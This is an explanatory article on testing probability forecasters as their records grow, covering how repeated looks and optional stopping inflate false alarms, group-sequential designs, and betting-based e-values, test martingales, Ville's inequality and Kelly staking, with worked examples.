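# Sequential and anytime-valid testing of forecasters as their records accumulate

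## What goes wrong when a forecasting record is checked again and again?

A probability forecast is a probability that someone states for an event before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that the economy shrinks next quarter. A single forecast can hardly be right or wrong, since a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and a dry day. Judging a forecaster therefore takes a record of many forecasts and outcomes, which grows one outcome at a time. Weather services and economists keep such records, as do some people who try to predict how AI models will behave. Sequential testing is the branch of statistics for evidence that arrives in this way, when the people analyzing the data can watch it come in and choose when to draw a conclusion.

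Grading a forecast requires a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. A widely used one is the Brier score, (y − p)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. The Brier score is proper, which means that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. If the event has true probability π, the expected score is (p − π)² + π(1 − π), and the forecaster controls only the first term. Someone who believes 80% but says 100% worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.20. The logarithmic score is also proper, but Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, note that two proper rules may rank a pair of imperfect forecasters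 differently, which is a reason to choose a rule before the outcomes arrive.

A good average score proves little by itself, because anyone who says 5% every day about an event that happens on 5% of days will average 0.0475. It is more useful to compare the forecaster with a baseline, a simple rival forecast such as "the rate will stay as it was". Against a baseline of 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens, a forecaster who says 80% gains 0.21 when the event occurs and loses 0.39 when it does not. Each score difference is the baseline's score minus the forecaster's, and the average difference over the record is the forecaster's lead.

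A forecaster can lead a baseline by luck alone. A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim it tries to refute, which here is that the forecaster is no better than the baseline. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines the p-value as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions behind the analysis were true. Suppose that after 100 forecasts the average lead is 0.05 and the individual score differences have a standard deviation of 0.30. The standard error of the average is then 0.30/√100 = 0.03, so the lead is 1.67 standard errors and the p-value is about 4.8%. Evaluators conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%. This rule has a false-alarm rate of 5%, meaning that it rejects a true null hypothesis only 5% of the time. As Patra and Jha stress, that rate holds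 only if the evaluator fixes the plan in advance.

### Why the 5% does not survive repeated looks

The 5% error rate applies to a single test on a date fixed in advance. If a thousand forecasters are all exactly as good as the baseline, about 50 of them will test as significantly better or worse than it on any such date, but the group changes from date to date. A forecaster whose difference is significant after 200 outcomes has often lost that significance by the 300th, and by then others have gained it. An evaluator who tests on both dates and counts every significant result will therefore flag more than 5% of the forecasters. The total is less than 10%, because the first 200 outcomes enter both tests and so the two groups overlap.

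In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much repeated looks raise the false-positive rate. *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* (Ludbrook, 2003) reprints their rates for ten or more looks, along with the stricter thresholds that would bring the overall rate back to 5%. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) gives the rates for two and five looks.

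| Looks, each at 5% | False-alarm rate, normally distributed data | False-alarm rate, yes/no data | Threshold per look that restores 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | – | 3.0% |
| 5 | 14% | – | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19.4% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 17.1% | – |
| 100 | 37.4% | 22.7% | – |

Patra and Jha's own simulation of a study with 100 looks gave 37.6%, almost the same. The yes/no column is lower because no alarm is possible in the first five looks. Even five heads in a row from a fair coin has a two-sided p-value of 6.25%. A tally of which forecaster came closer on each event is yes/no data. Brier score differences vary in size as well as in sign, so the normal column is probably the better guide for them.

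If a standard significance test is repeated forever as a record grows, it is certain to give a false alarm eventually. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, derived this from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how large a random sum can become. Suppose the null hypothesis is true, and let S be the sum of n independent observations with mean 0 and variance 1. The test rejects when S exceeds a√n, where the constant a sets how strict the test is. The theorem implies that S comes close to √(2n ln ln n) infinitely often. Since √(2 ln ln n) grows without limit, it eventually passes any a, so S exceeds a√n infinitely often with probability 1. Robbins used a = 3.09, which gives a false alarm only one time in a thousand when the test is done once, but an experimenter who can keep adding observations indefinitely is still certain to reject the true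 null hypothesis.

The growth is very slow, though. √(2 ln ln n) passes 1.96, the usual two-sided 5% line, at about n = 920, but it reaches 3.09 only when n has more than fifty digits. For a record of ordinary length, the table matters more than the theorem, and it shows that most of the rise in the false-positive rate comes early. Going from one look to ten adds over 14 percentage points, while going from fifty to a hundred adds about 5.

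Henzi and Ziegel measured this effect in simulated forecasting records. For each event they drew two competing forecasts at random between 0 and 1. In one case they set the event's true probability exactly halfway between the two, so that neither forecaster had an advantage on the Brier score. They then applied a one-sided t-test at the 5% level to a record of 600 forecasts, stopping early if the result was significant after 150, 300 or 450. The test rejected the true null hypothesis in 12% of runs. Counting the final test, this makes four looks, and 12% falls between the table's figures for two and five looks, as expected. They also tried one and five early stops, and they put the highest rate for commonly used tests at 15%. With the same number of evenly spaced stops, the rejection rate exceeded 5% at every record length they tried, from 150 forecasts to 2,400.

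### How it happens with forecasters

The simplest mistake is to end an evaluation when the results happen to look good. Statisticians call it optional stopping when someone decides when to stop and report after looking at the results so far. People can do this without meaning to deceive. Robbins described an unscrupulous experimenter and an unwary statistician, then added that "the two are often the same person". *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces one of the earliest warnings to William Feller, who in 1940 saw the practice in research on extra-sensory perception, where subjects guessed cards, a kind of forecasting. The paper also cites an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, published in 2012, in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether the results were significant.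 The lead author of a well-known study of "power posing" later recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the results after each batch, which she wrote had "seemed like saving money" at the time.

An advocate can do the same harm while the record continues, by testing it every week and announcing the result only when the p-value is below 5%. Readers don't see the results from the other weeks. Fifty weekly checks give the 32% false-positive rate in the table, and if the forecaster's lead later disappears, the advocate is unlikely to announce it. This variant is harder to police than the first because each announcement accurately reports the p-value that the fixed-date test gave that day.

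Henzi and Ziegel observe that researchers often try a forecasting method on a small, manageable part of the data and continue only if the results are encouraging. The harm depends on what they do next. Ludbrook describes laboratory workers who find a result not quite significant, run "a few more experiments", test again, and continue until they reach 5% or give up, which is ordinary optional stopping. An evaluator could instead drop every pilot in which the forecaster trails the baseline, double the length of the others, and run a single one-sided 5% test on the pooled record at the end. Over all the forecasters she started with, the false-alarm rate stays below 5%, since dropping pilots can only remove rejections. However, half of the forecasters who are no better than the baseline pass the pilot, and nearly all the eventual false alarms occur among them. With normally distributed data,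 9.75% of the completed evaluations of such forecasters end in a false alarm, and the completed evaluations are the ones that get published. If the outcomes are independent, testing only the data collected after the pilot would bring this rate back to 5%.

Some statisticians deny that the number of looks should matter. On a Bayesian view, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible answers, and updates it with the data. The reasons for stopping do not affect the calculation. Ramdas and colleagues accept this when the prior states what the analyst actually believed before seeing any data. They object that problems arise quickly when analysts use default or convenient priors to test a null hypothesis that covers many possible distributions, as "no better than the baseline" does. Someone who uses forecasts privately may be content with her own prior, but an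 evaluator who publishes verdicts for strangers cannot assume that they share hers. She can give all of them a known false-alarm rate.

### Older remedies and their need for an end

The simplest protection is to fix the number of forecasts in advance and test once. Robbins thought this would often be too rigid in practice and considered a compromise in which the sample size may vary between a set minimum and maximum. With a fixed number, an evaluator who plans on 600 outcomes cannot draw a conclusion that carries the test's guarantee after only 400, however good or bad the record looks.

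A second approach is to plan several looks and use a stricter threshold at each. Dividing 5% by the number of looks keeps the overall false-positive rate within 5%, but it is stricter than necessary because successive tests share most of their data. For ten looks it gives 0.5% each, but *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) recounts McPherson's finding that 1.07% is enough. Group-sequential designs, developed for clinical trials, apply this approach by testing after each planned batch of data. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) compares the main versions for five looks. Stuart Pocock's design requires a test statistic of 2.41 at every look, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's design requires 2.04 × √(5/k) at look k, so the threshold falls from 4.56 at the first look to 2.04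 at the last.

With the second pattern, planned looks add little to the required sample size. The trial protocol *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy*, on when to begin dialysis in intensive care, schedules analyses after 90, 180 and 270 deaths at significance levels of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. The overall false-alarm rate remains 5%, and the two extra looks raise the required number of patients from 546 to 560.

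Such schedules can become unreliable when the looks don't happen as planned. DeMets and Lan describe the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which tested the drug propranolol and stopped almost a year early, after the sixth of seven planned looks, with a statistic of 2.82 against a required 2.23. Critics later noted that the monitoring board had met by the calendar and not after equal numbers of deaths, and asked how an extra meeting would have affected the thresholds. Lan and DeMets answered with alpha spending, where alpha is the permitted false-alarm rate, here 5%. A function chosen beforehand sets how much of the 5% the evaluator may have used once a given fraction of the planned information is in. One common choice allows 5% × ln(1 + 1.718t) by fraction t. With 600 planned forecasts and looks at 150, 300, 450 and 600, the cumulative allowance is 1.8%, 3.1%, 4.1% and 5%. The evaluator need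 not announce the number or dates of the looks in advance. Scheduling extra looks because the trend is favourable gains little under the common spending functions, but someone who deliberately exploits a badly chosen function can double the false-alarm rate.

But t is a fraction of a total that the evaluator must know or estimate, and a forecaster's record usually has no fixed total. If the plan said 600 and the forecaster keeps going, the budget is used up at the 600th outcome, and no later result can count. If the evaluator allows for 6,000 to be safe, the same function releases only 0.2% by the 150th forecast. The evaluator can estimate the total along the way, but the estimate changes. Wetterslev and colleagues tried this on trials of cooling for comatose survivors of cardiac arrest, a record that, like a forecaster's, grew without a planned end. Four trials together had reached a p-value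 of 5%, and international guidelines recommended the treatment for ten years. Based on those four trials, the required total was 977 patients. Adding a fifth trial with conflicting results removed the significance and raised the required total to 2,040.

An evaluator could also use half of the remaining budget at every look, so that it never runs out. The threshold at the tenth look would then be about 0.005%, compared with 1.07% if ten looks were planned. Methods based on e-values, a different measure of evidence, don't require the number or timing of looks to be set in advance. In Patra and Jha's simulation with 100 looks, the e-value procedure they chose raised false alarms in 2.2% of studies.

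## How does betting turn a growing record into evidence?

If a baseline gives the right probabilities, nobody can expect to profit by betting at the odds those probabilities imply. Someone who bets at those odds and turns 1 euro into 50 has either been very lucky or found evidence that the probabilities are wrong. An e-value measures evidence as the winnings of an imaginary bettor. Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, argues that a wide audience will understand such a number more easily than a p-value, partly because everyone knows that gamblers sometimes win by luck.

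### The game, forecast by forecast

In a simple example, each event in a series has two possible outcomes, and the baseline gives each a 50% chance. The forecaster names one outcome for each event and gives it an 80% chance. The null hypothesis is that the baseline is right, so the outcome she names has a 50% chance each time, whatever has happened before. Fair odds are then even, so a bettor gets back double the stake if the outcome they bet on happens and nothing if it does not.

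The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each outcome, he stakes 60% of his current wealth on the outcome the forecaster expects and keeps the other 40%. If she is right (a hit), the stake doubles and his wealth is multiplied by 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.6. If she is wrong (a miss), he loses the stake and his wealth is multiplied by 0.4. After h hits and m misses, his wealth is therefore 1.6ʰ × 0.4ᵐ.

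The factor for a hit, 1.6, equals 0.8/0.5, the probability the forecaster gave to what happened divided by the baseline's probability for it. The factor for a miss is likewise 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Statisticians call each factor a likelihood ratio. The bettor's wealth is therefore the likelihood ratio for the whole record, and its logarithm is the forecaster's total lead over the baseline on the logarithmic score.

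| Record | Bettor's wealth | One-sided p-value if the number of forecasts was fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hits in 7 | 26.8 | 0.8% |
| 8 hits in 10 | 6.9 | 5.5% |
| 15 hits in 20 | 11.8 | 2.1% |
| 16 hits in 20 | 47 | 0.6% |

Old and new evidence are combined by multiplying, so two runs of eight hits in ten, each of which multiplies the bettor's money by about 6.9, together multiply it by about 47. The level that counts as strong evidence is partly a matter of convention. Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. Shafer (2025), in *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, cites a convention that treats 4 as serious evidence and 10 as strong. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 20, and seven straight hits are enough to pass it.

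As Shafer points out, an ordinary significance test is also a bet, but an all-or-nothing one. Testing at the 5% level amounts to paying 1 for a ticket that returns 20 if the result falls in the rejection region and 0 otherwise. A researcher whose result just misses significance has lost her whole stake. If she then runs a few more experiments and tests the pooled data again, she is betting with money she no longer has. The bettor in the example never stakes all his money, so he can always keep betting.

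### E-values, test martingales and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The bettor's wealth after any fixed number of forecasts is an e-value. Under the null hypothesis, his wealth after one forecast is 1.6 or 0.4 with equal probability, which averages 1. After two it is 2.56, 0.64, 0.64 or 0.16, which again averages 1. After twenty the average is still 1, but only because a few very lucky runs end with far more than that. A typical run, with ten hits in twenty, leaves him with about 0.01.

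The path of his wealth is a test martingale, a process that starts at 1, never becomes negative, and has an expected next value equal to its present value under the null hypothesis, given everything that has happened so far. If the expected next value can also be lower, the process is a test supermartingale. The same bets can therefore test the broader claim that the outcomes the forecaster names never have more than a 50% chance. If the chance is π, the expected factor is 1.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 1.2π, which is at most 1 whenever π is at most 50%.

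A stopping time is any rule for when to stop that uses only the data so far, such as "stop at the first miss after ten forecasts". An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, so it stays valid under optional stopping, where the decision to stop depends on the data. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, warn that a series of e-values calculated separately for each date need not be an e-process, because someone could stop on whichever date gives a large one. Multiplying factors that were each fair given the past does produce an e-process.

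The definition also covers null hypotheses with several possible probabilities. Suppose the null hypothesis is that every outcome she names has the same chance of occurring, either 50% or 55%. The bettor plays two games on the same outcomes, one at the fair odds for each probability, and reports the smaller of his two fortunes. After sixteen hits in twenty, he has 47 in the first game and 15.7 in the second, so he reports 15.7. Whichever probability is right, the game played at its odds is fair, and he never reports more than his fortune in that game.

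### Why the wealth rarely becomes large by luck

Let Wₜ be the bettor's wealth after t forecasts and Bₜ the factor by which his bet on forecast t multiplies it. He chooses each stake using only information available before the outcome, and under the null hypothesis no such stake has a positive expected profit. Given everything up to forecast t − 1, the expected value of Bₜ is therefore at most 1, so the expected value of Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁Bₜ is at most Wₜ₋₁. Averaging over all possible pasts gives E(Wₜ) ≤ E(Wₜ₋₁) ≤ … ≤ W₀ = 1.

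Suppose the bettor stops as soon as his wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted false-alarm rate. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so his expected wealth after N forecasts is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that he has reached 1/α by then. He holds at least 1/α in those cases and never less than 0 in the others, so his expected wealth is at least p/α. Therefore p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. This bound holds for every N, so the probability that his wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α.

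By Ville's inequality with α = 5%, a bettor facing a correct baseline has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting stake, even if the record continues forever and someone checks it after every outcome. A standard test repeated in this way is certain to reject the true null hypothesis eventually.

The proof does not require the bettor to plan his bets in advance. He may change his stake from one forecast to the next, skip forecasts, or stop for reasons he never explains, provided that he fixes each stake before the outcome is known. The forecasts can even cover different kinds of events. Shafer imagines a weather forecaster who decides each day on a whim whether to forecast rain or temperature, and a doubter who bets against those forecasts, starting with 1 dollar and never risking more than he has. If the doubter has 1,000 dollars after a year or two, his winnings are evidence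 against her forecasts. Here the forecaster sets the odds, so her probabilities are the null hypothesis, whereas in the 80% example the bettor uses her forecasts to bet against the baseline.

Ville's inequality gives an upper limit, and the true false-alarm rate is often lower. de la Peña, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, account for the whole difference. For a threshold b, they show that

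1 = b × P(wealth reaches b) + overshoot + expected losses + wealth left over.

The overshoot is the expected amount by which the wealth jumps past b. The expected losses come from odds that are worse than fair, and the leftover wealth is in runs that have not reached b. In the 80% example, only the overshoot matters, because the odds are exactly fair and the wealth in unsuccessful runs eventually shrinks to zero. The bettor cannot land exactly on 20. For example, a seventh straight hit takes him from 16.8 to 26.8. The probability that he ever passes 20 under the null hypothesis is therefore about 3.7%.

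An evaluator can use this slack by agreeing to an end date, as de la Peña and colleagues explain. If she commits to at most 20 forecasts, she can lower the threshold in the example from 20 to 16, and the false-alarm rate is still only 4.5%. Six straight hits are then enough to reach it. But if she keeps watching indefinitely, the rate rises to about 5.6%.

### How much to stake

Ville's inequality holds for any stakes fixed beforehand, so the choice of stake matters only for how quickly the wealth grows when the null hypothesis is false. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the best choice in 1956 for a gambler who knows that a coin is biased and can bet on it at even odds. If the true probability of a hit is q and the gambler stakes a fraction f of his wealth each time, the expected logarithm of the factor is

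g(f) = q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

This is the growth rate, and it is highest at f = 2q − 1. For q = 80% the best stake is 60%, as in the example, which gives a growth rate of 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.193, or about 21% per forecast. Wealth reaches 20 when its logarithm reaches ln 20 = 3.00, which at this rate takes 3.00/0.193, or about 16 forecasts. The average wait is slightly longer, about 17, because the last hit usually carries the wealth well past 20. The wait varies a lot. The bettor reaches 20 after seven forecasts 21% of the time and after thirteen or fewer 54% of the time.

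Kelly maximized the expected logarithm of wealth rather than expected wealth because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. Over a long record, the average change in log wealth per forecast settles close to the growth rate. Ramdas and colleagues add that for independent, identically distributed outcomes and a high threshold, this choice also minimizes the expected time to reach the threshold.

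To maximize his expected wealth, the bettor would stake everything on every forecast. His expected wealth would grow by 60% per forecast, compared with 36% for the Kelly stake, and would reach 110 after ten forecasts. But he would have an 11% chance of ending with 1,024 and an 89% chance of ending with nothing. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it, because a bettor with nothing can never recover, however strong the later evidence. Kelly described a case where it would make sense, in which a gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings.

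A bettor can also stake too much without staking everything. Even if the forecaster is right 80% of the time, a bettor who stakes more than about 93% of his wealth each time will lose nearly all of it in the long run. The more common danger is that the forecaster is overconfident and is right less than 80% of the time. The table below compares a bettor who knows how often she is right and stakes accordingly with one who trusts her stated 80% and stakes 60% of his wealth.

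| How often she is right | Best stake | Growth rate at best stake | Forecasts to reach 20 | Growth rate at 60% stake | Forecasts to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.020 | 149 | −0.085 | wealth shrinks |
| 65% | 30% | 0.046 | 66 | −0.015 | wealth shrinks |
| 70% | 40% | 0.082 | 36 | 0.054 | 55 |
| 80% | 60% | 0.193 | 16 | 0.193 | 16 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.368 | 8 | 0.331 | 9 |

A forecaster who says 80% and is right 65% of the time has information that the baseline lacks, but a bettor who bets as if her 80% were correct will go broke. Low wealth is therefore poor evidence for the null hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bettor who never stakes anything, so his wealth stays at 1 however wrong the null hypothesis is.

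The table also shows that being right 60% of the time instead of 80% makes the wait about nine times as long, even for a bettor who knows the true rate. Near 50%, the growth rate is roughly proportional to the square of the forecaster's advantage, so halving a small advantage quadruples the wait.

### When nobody knows how good the forecaster is

A cautious bettor can stake only part of the Kelly amount. Staking half of it, or 30% of current capital, lowers the growth rate from 0.193 to 0.139 if the forecaster's 80% is right. If she is right only 65% of the time, a 30% stake gives the highest growth rate.

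He can also divide his money, for example by putting a third into each of three pots and always staking 20% of the first, 40% of the second and 60% of the third. Averages of e-values are e-values, so his total wealth still obeys Ville's inequality if he chooses the pots and their shares before seeing the data. After 70 hits in 100, the pots have grown by factors of 432, 3,745 and 224, and his total wealth by a factor of about 1,470. He always has at least a third of what he would have had by putting everything in the best pot. When a forecaster is right 70% of the time, tripling the money at the best growth rate takes about 13 forecasts, so not knowing which pot is best delays him by at most about that long.

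Statisticians call this the method of mixtures. In an alternative, the plug-in method, the bettor estimates the hit rate from the record so far and stakes accordingly. He can't safely use the observed frequency, because after a first hit it is 100%, so he would stake everything on the second forecast and lose it all if she missed. A safer estimate is (hits + 1)/(forecasts + 2). It starts at 50%, so he stakes nothing, and rises to 67% after a first hit, so he stakes a third of his money. With this estimate, the plug-in method gives exactly the same wealth as a mixture that spreads the money evenly over all hit rates from 0 to 100%.

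Because the plug-in bettor has to estimate the hit rate as he goes, he has only 10.3 after sixteen hits in twenty, compared with 47 for the bettor who used 80% from the start. He also bets against the forecaster whenever his estimate falls below 50%, so large winnings are evidence only that her hit rate isn't 50%, and she could be consistently worse than chance. An evaluator who wants evidence that she is better than chance should leave out the bets against her.

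### From Ville to the present

In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville took the word "martingale", which gamblers had long used for betting strategies, and applied it to the changing wealth of someone who bets against a probability distribution. Besides the inequality, he proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some betting strategy, starting with 1 and never going into debt, would make the bettor infinitely rich if the event happened. Calling an event very improbable is therefore equivalent to saying that a bettor could have made a fortune from it.

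In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed sequential tests that track a likelihood ratio, like the one in the 80% example, until it crosses one of two limits. The statistician rejects the null hypothesis at the upper limit and accepts it at the lower one. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* finds that betting for the highest growth rate leads to Wald's test when there is a single null hypothesis and a single alternative. However, *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) explains that tests based on a test martingale, unlike Wald's, do not end by accepting the null hypothesis. They follow the "tests of power one" that Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced in the late 1960s, which have only an upper limit. If the null hypothesis is false in a way the test can detect, such a test will eventually reject it with probability 1. Having no lower limit suits a forecaster's record,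 which may look unconvincing for years without anyone having to declare the baseline correct.

According to Ramdas and colleagues, these ideas remained a niche until around 2017. Vladimir Vovk had proposed in the early 1990s that statisticians read a large value of a test martingale directly as evidence. He and Glenn Shafer rebuilt probability theory as a game between a forecaster and a sceptic in books published in 2001 and 2019. Shafer presented the betting approach to the Royal Statistical Society in 2020, in the paper that became *Testing by betting*, and called the result a betting score. Vovk and Ruodu Wang introduced the name "e-value", with the e standing for both evidence and expectation. In the 2025 edition of *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, Ramdas and Wang (2024) write that the term is about five years old and that many statisticians know little beyond its definition.

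In *Safe Testing*, Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020) studied null hypotheses that cover many distributions at once. They proved that useful e-values exist for very general problems of this kind, and proposed choosing the e-value with the highest growth rate in the worst case, meaning under whichever alternative makes it grow most slowly. In the 80% example, a bettor who is sure only that the forecaster is right at least 70% of the time would therefore stake 40%.

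In *E-values* (2026), the July issue of the magazine ERCIM News, Martin Larsson, Aaditya Ramdas and Johannes Ruf report that for any null hypothesis, however many distributions it covers, there is a bet whose payoff has the highest expected logarithm once the bettor has chosen an alternative. Repeating that bet every round is not always the best long-run strategy, because against some null hypotheses the bettor does better by betting on the next two outcomes together, then on the next four, and so on.

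### What the freedom to stop costs

The editors of the special issue, Peter Grünwald, Wouter Koolen and Johanna Ziegel, acknowledge that analyses based on e-values "may sometimes require more data" than tests with a fixed sample size. In the 80% example, an evaluator who fixes the number of forecasts at 16 can reject the null hypothesis after at least 12 hits. Her false-alarm rate is 3.8%, and she has an 80% chance of detecting a forecaster who is right 80% of the time. The bettor has only a 65% chance of reaching 20 by the 16th forecast, and that chance doesn't reach 79% until the 22nd.

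But he often finishes early. With a limit of 22 forecasts, he uses 14.4 on average if the forecaster is as good as she says, fewer than the 16 that the fixed-length test requires. If the baseline is right, he nearly always uses all 22, so the test takes longer mostly for forecasters who are no better than the baseline.

In ERCIM News, Yongxi Long and Erik van Zwet report a much larger study of how many extra patients e-values require. They took more than 20,000 clinical trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and simulated how the data in each might have accumulated, up to and beyond the original sample size. About 30% of the original trials had reached statistical significance. To match that rate, e-values designed for the smallest effect that would matter to patients needed a planned sample about 1.8 times the original. Because some trials could stop early, the average sample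 used was about 1.5 times the original.

That average includes many treatments with little or no effect, whose trials run to the end. If the 70% of trials that never reach significance all use the full 1.8 times their original size, the successful ones must stop at about 0.8 times theirs on average. Grünwald and colleagues found something similar in preliminary experiments with data from real effects, where their version of the t-test needed about as much data as the standard one when it could stop early.

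## What may be claimed on the day the record looks best?

Suppose a bettor follows a forecaster's advice for a year, betting against a baseline. He starts with 1, has 100 in May and is down to 8 by December. Someone promoting the forecaster may want to cite the 100, but whether that is justified depends on what they claim it shows.

An evaluator may report that the bettor's wealth crossed 20 if she named that threshold before the betting began. Ville's inequality keeps the false-alarm rate within 5% however long the record runs, so the rejection stands even if the bettor later loses money or nobody noticed the crossing at the time.

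She may also report an e-value equal to his wealth when she stopped, provided her decision to stop was based only on information available at the time. Stopping in December gives an e-value of 8, while stopping in May because 100 seemed convincing enough would have given 100. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) treats such an e-value as sensible for a study to report, because later researchers can multiply it by the e-values from their own experiments.

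But she can't keep the record open until December and then present 100 as the evidence. In May she didn't know that his wealth had peaked, and if it had gone on to 1,000 she would now be quoting that instead. Quoting the peak takes the highest value from every run, including the runs that never reach 100, where someone who had planned to stop at 100 would have to accept whatever wealth was left.

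In the earlier example, the bettor stakes 60% of his wealth at even odds. If the baseline is right, his wealth after two forecasts averages 1. But his highest wealth so far, counting the initial 1, is 2.56, 1.6, 1 or 1 with equal probability, which averages 1.54. Because this average exceeds 1, the peak is not an e-value. Choe and Ramdas (2024), in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations*, point out that the average peak can grow without limit while the null hypothesis is true.

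Choe and Ramdas also show that a stopping rule can invalidate a test, even without looking ahead, if it uses information that the test ignores. They simulated yes/no outcomes, each with an independent 30% chance of being a 1, and tested the true null hypothesis that the outcomes were independent with a constant chance. One test bet only on a summary of how far each outcome departed from those before it. Its bets are fair given only those summaries, but Choe and Ramdas stopped it at the first run of five zeros, a rule that requires the raw outcomes. Over 10,000 runs, the wealth at stopping averaged 1.39, while an e-value may average at most 1 under a true null. An evaluator who sees more than the bettor can make this mistake when choosing when to stop.

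### The peak as a p-value

The reciprocal of the peak is a p-value, although the peak itself is not an e-value. A peak of 100 gives a p-value of 1%. The p-value is at or below some level δ only if the wealth has reached 1/δ, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of that to δ. Because the inequality covers the whole record, the p-value is valid on any date, even one that the evaluator picks with hindsight. It is called an anytime-valid p-value, and it never rises as the record grows.

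Shafer, Shen and colleagues (2009), in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, measured how much more evidence this requires when a bettor spreads his money evenly over all hit rates. For records of 100 to 10,000 outcomes, the number of hits must be further from half than in an ordinary 1% test with a fixed sample size, but less than twice as far. After 100 forecasts at even odds, for instance, the ordinary two-sided test rejects at 64 hits, while the bettor needs 69 to multiply his starting money by more than 100.

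They also warn that a reported figure is a p-value "only if we learn the result no matter what it is". Suppose 1,000 forecasters are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each has a bettor who publishes only if his wealth reaches 20. On average, at most 50 bettors will publish, each with a correctly calculated p-value of 5% or less, and every one will be a false alarm. Anytime-valid methods protect against repeated looks at one record, but not against the other results going unpublished.

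### From a p-value back to an e-value

For any e-value e, 1/e is a p-value, but 1/p is not generally an e-value for a p-value p. An e-value must average at most 1 under the null hypothesis. An exact p-value is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average of any function of it is the area under that function's curve over that range. This area is infinite for 1/p but exactly 1 for 1/(2√p), so 1/(2√p) is an e-value.

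The conversion weakens the evidence considerably. A p-value of 5% becomes 2.2, one of 1% becomes 5, and only a p-value as low as 0.0625% reaches 20. Chugg and colleagues describe a trial of 50 patients that gives a p-value of 10%, after which the researchers' boss agrees to pay for another 30. Suppose the new patients alone give 1%. Converting both results and multiplying gives 1.58 × 5 = 7.9, which corresponds to a p-value of 13%, weaker evidence than either result alone. Betting from the start is usually much better. The conversion is mainly useful for old records. If an evaluator has only a p-value of 1% from a test on a date fixed in advance, a bettor can start from 5 and continue with new forecasts.

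### Discounting a peak

The same formula turns a peak into an e-value. Putting p = 1/y into 1/(2√p) gives √y/2, so a peak of 100 is worth 5. Functions that discount a peak in this way are called adjusters. An increasing function f is an adjuster if

∫₁^∞ f(y)/y² dy ≤ 1.

The y² comes from Ville's inequality, which bounds the probability that the peak reaches y by 1/y. In the worst case the probability equals 1/y, so the peak has probability density 1/y² and the integral is the average of f(peak). Without a discount, f(y) = y and the integral is infinite.

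Dawid, de Rooij and colleagues (2010), in *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability*, proved that this condition is necessary and sufficient, even if nobody knows the bettor's strategy in advance. In their proof, a second bettor secures the discounted amount by dividing his money into pots, each with a target. With each pot, he copies the first bettor's bets until he has multiplied the pot's money by its target, and then he stops betting that pot for good. With half the money in a pot with target 10 and half in a pot with target 100, a peak of 100 secures 5 + 50 = 55. But he has to choose the targets before he knows how high the first bettor's wealth will go, and with these targets a peak of 99 secures only 5 and a peak of 9 secures nothing. The adjuster √y/2 corresponds to never betting half of the money and spreading the rest over all targets above 1.

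Choe and Ramdas recommend (y − 1 − ln y)/(ln y)² as a default because it is a mixture of many adjusters and needs no tuning. The table compares it with three other adjusters.

| Peak y | √y/2 | √y − 1 | 0.1 × y^0.9 | Default mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 5 | 9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 31 | 50 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 999 | 25,119 | 5,239 |

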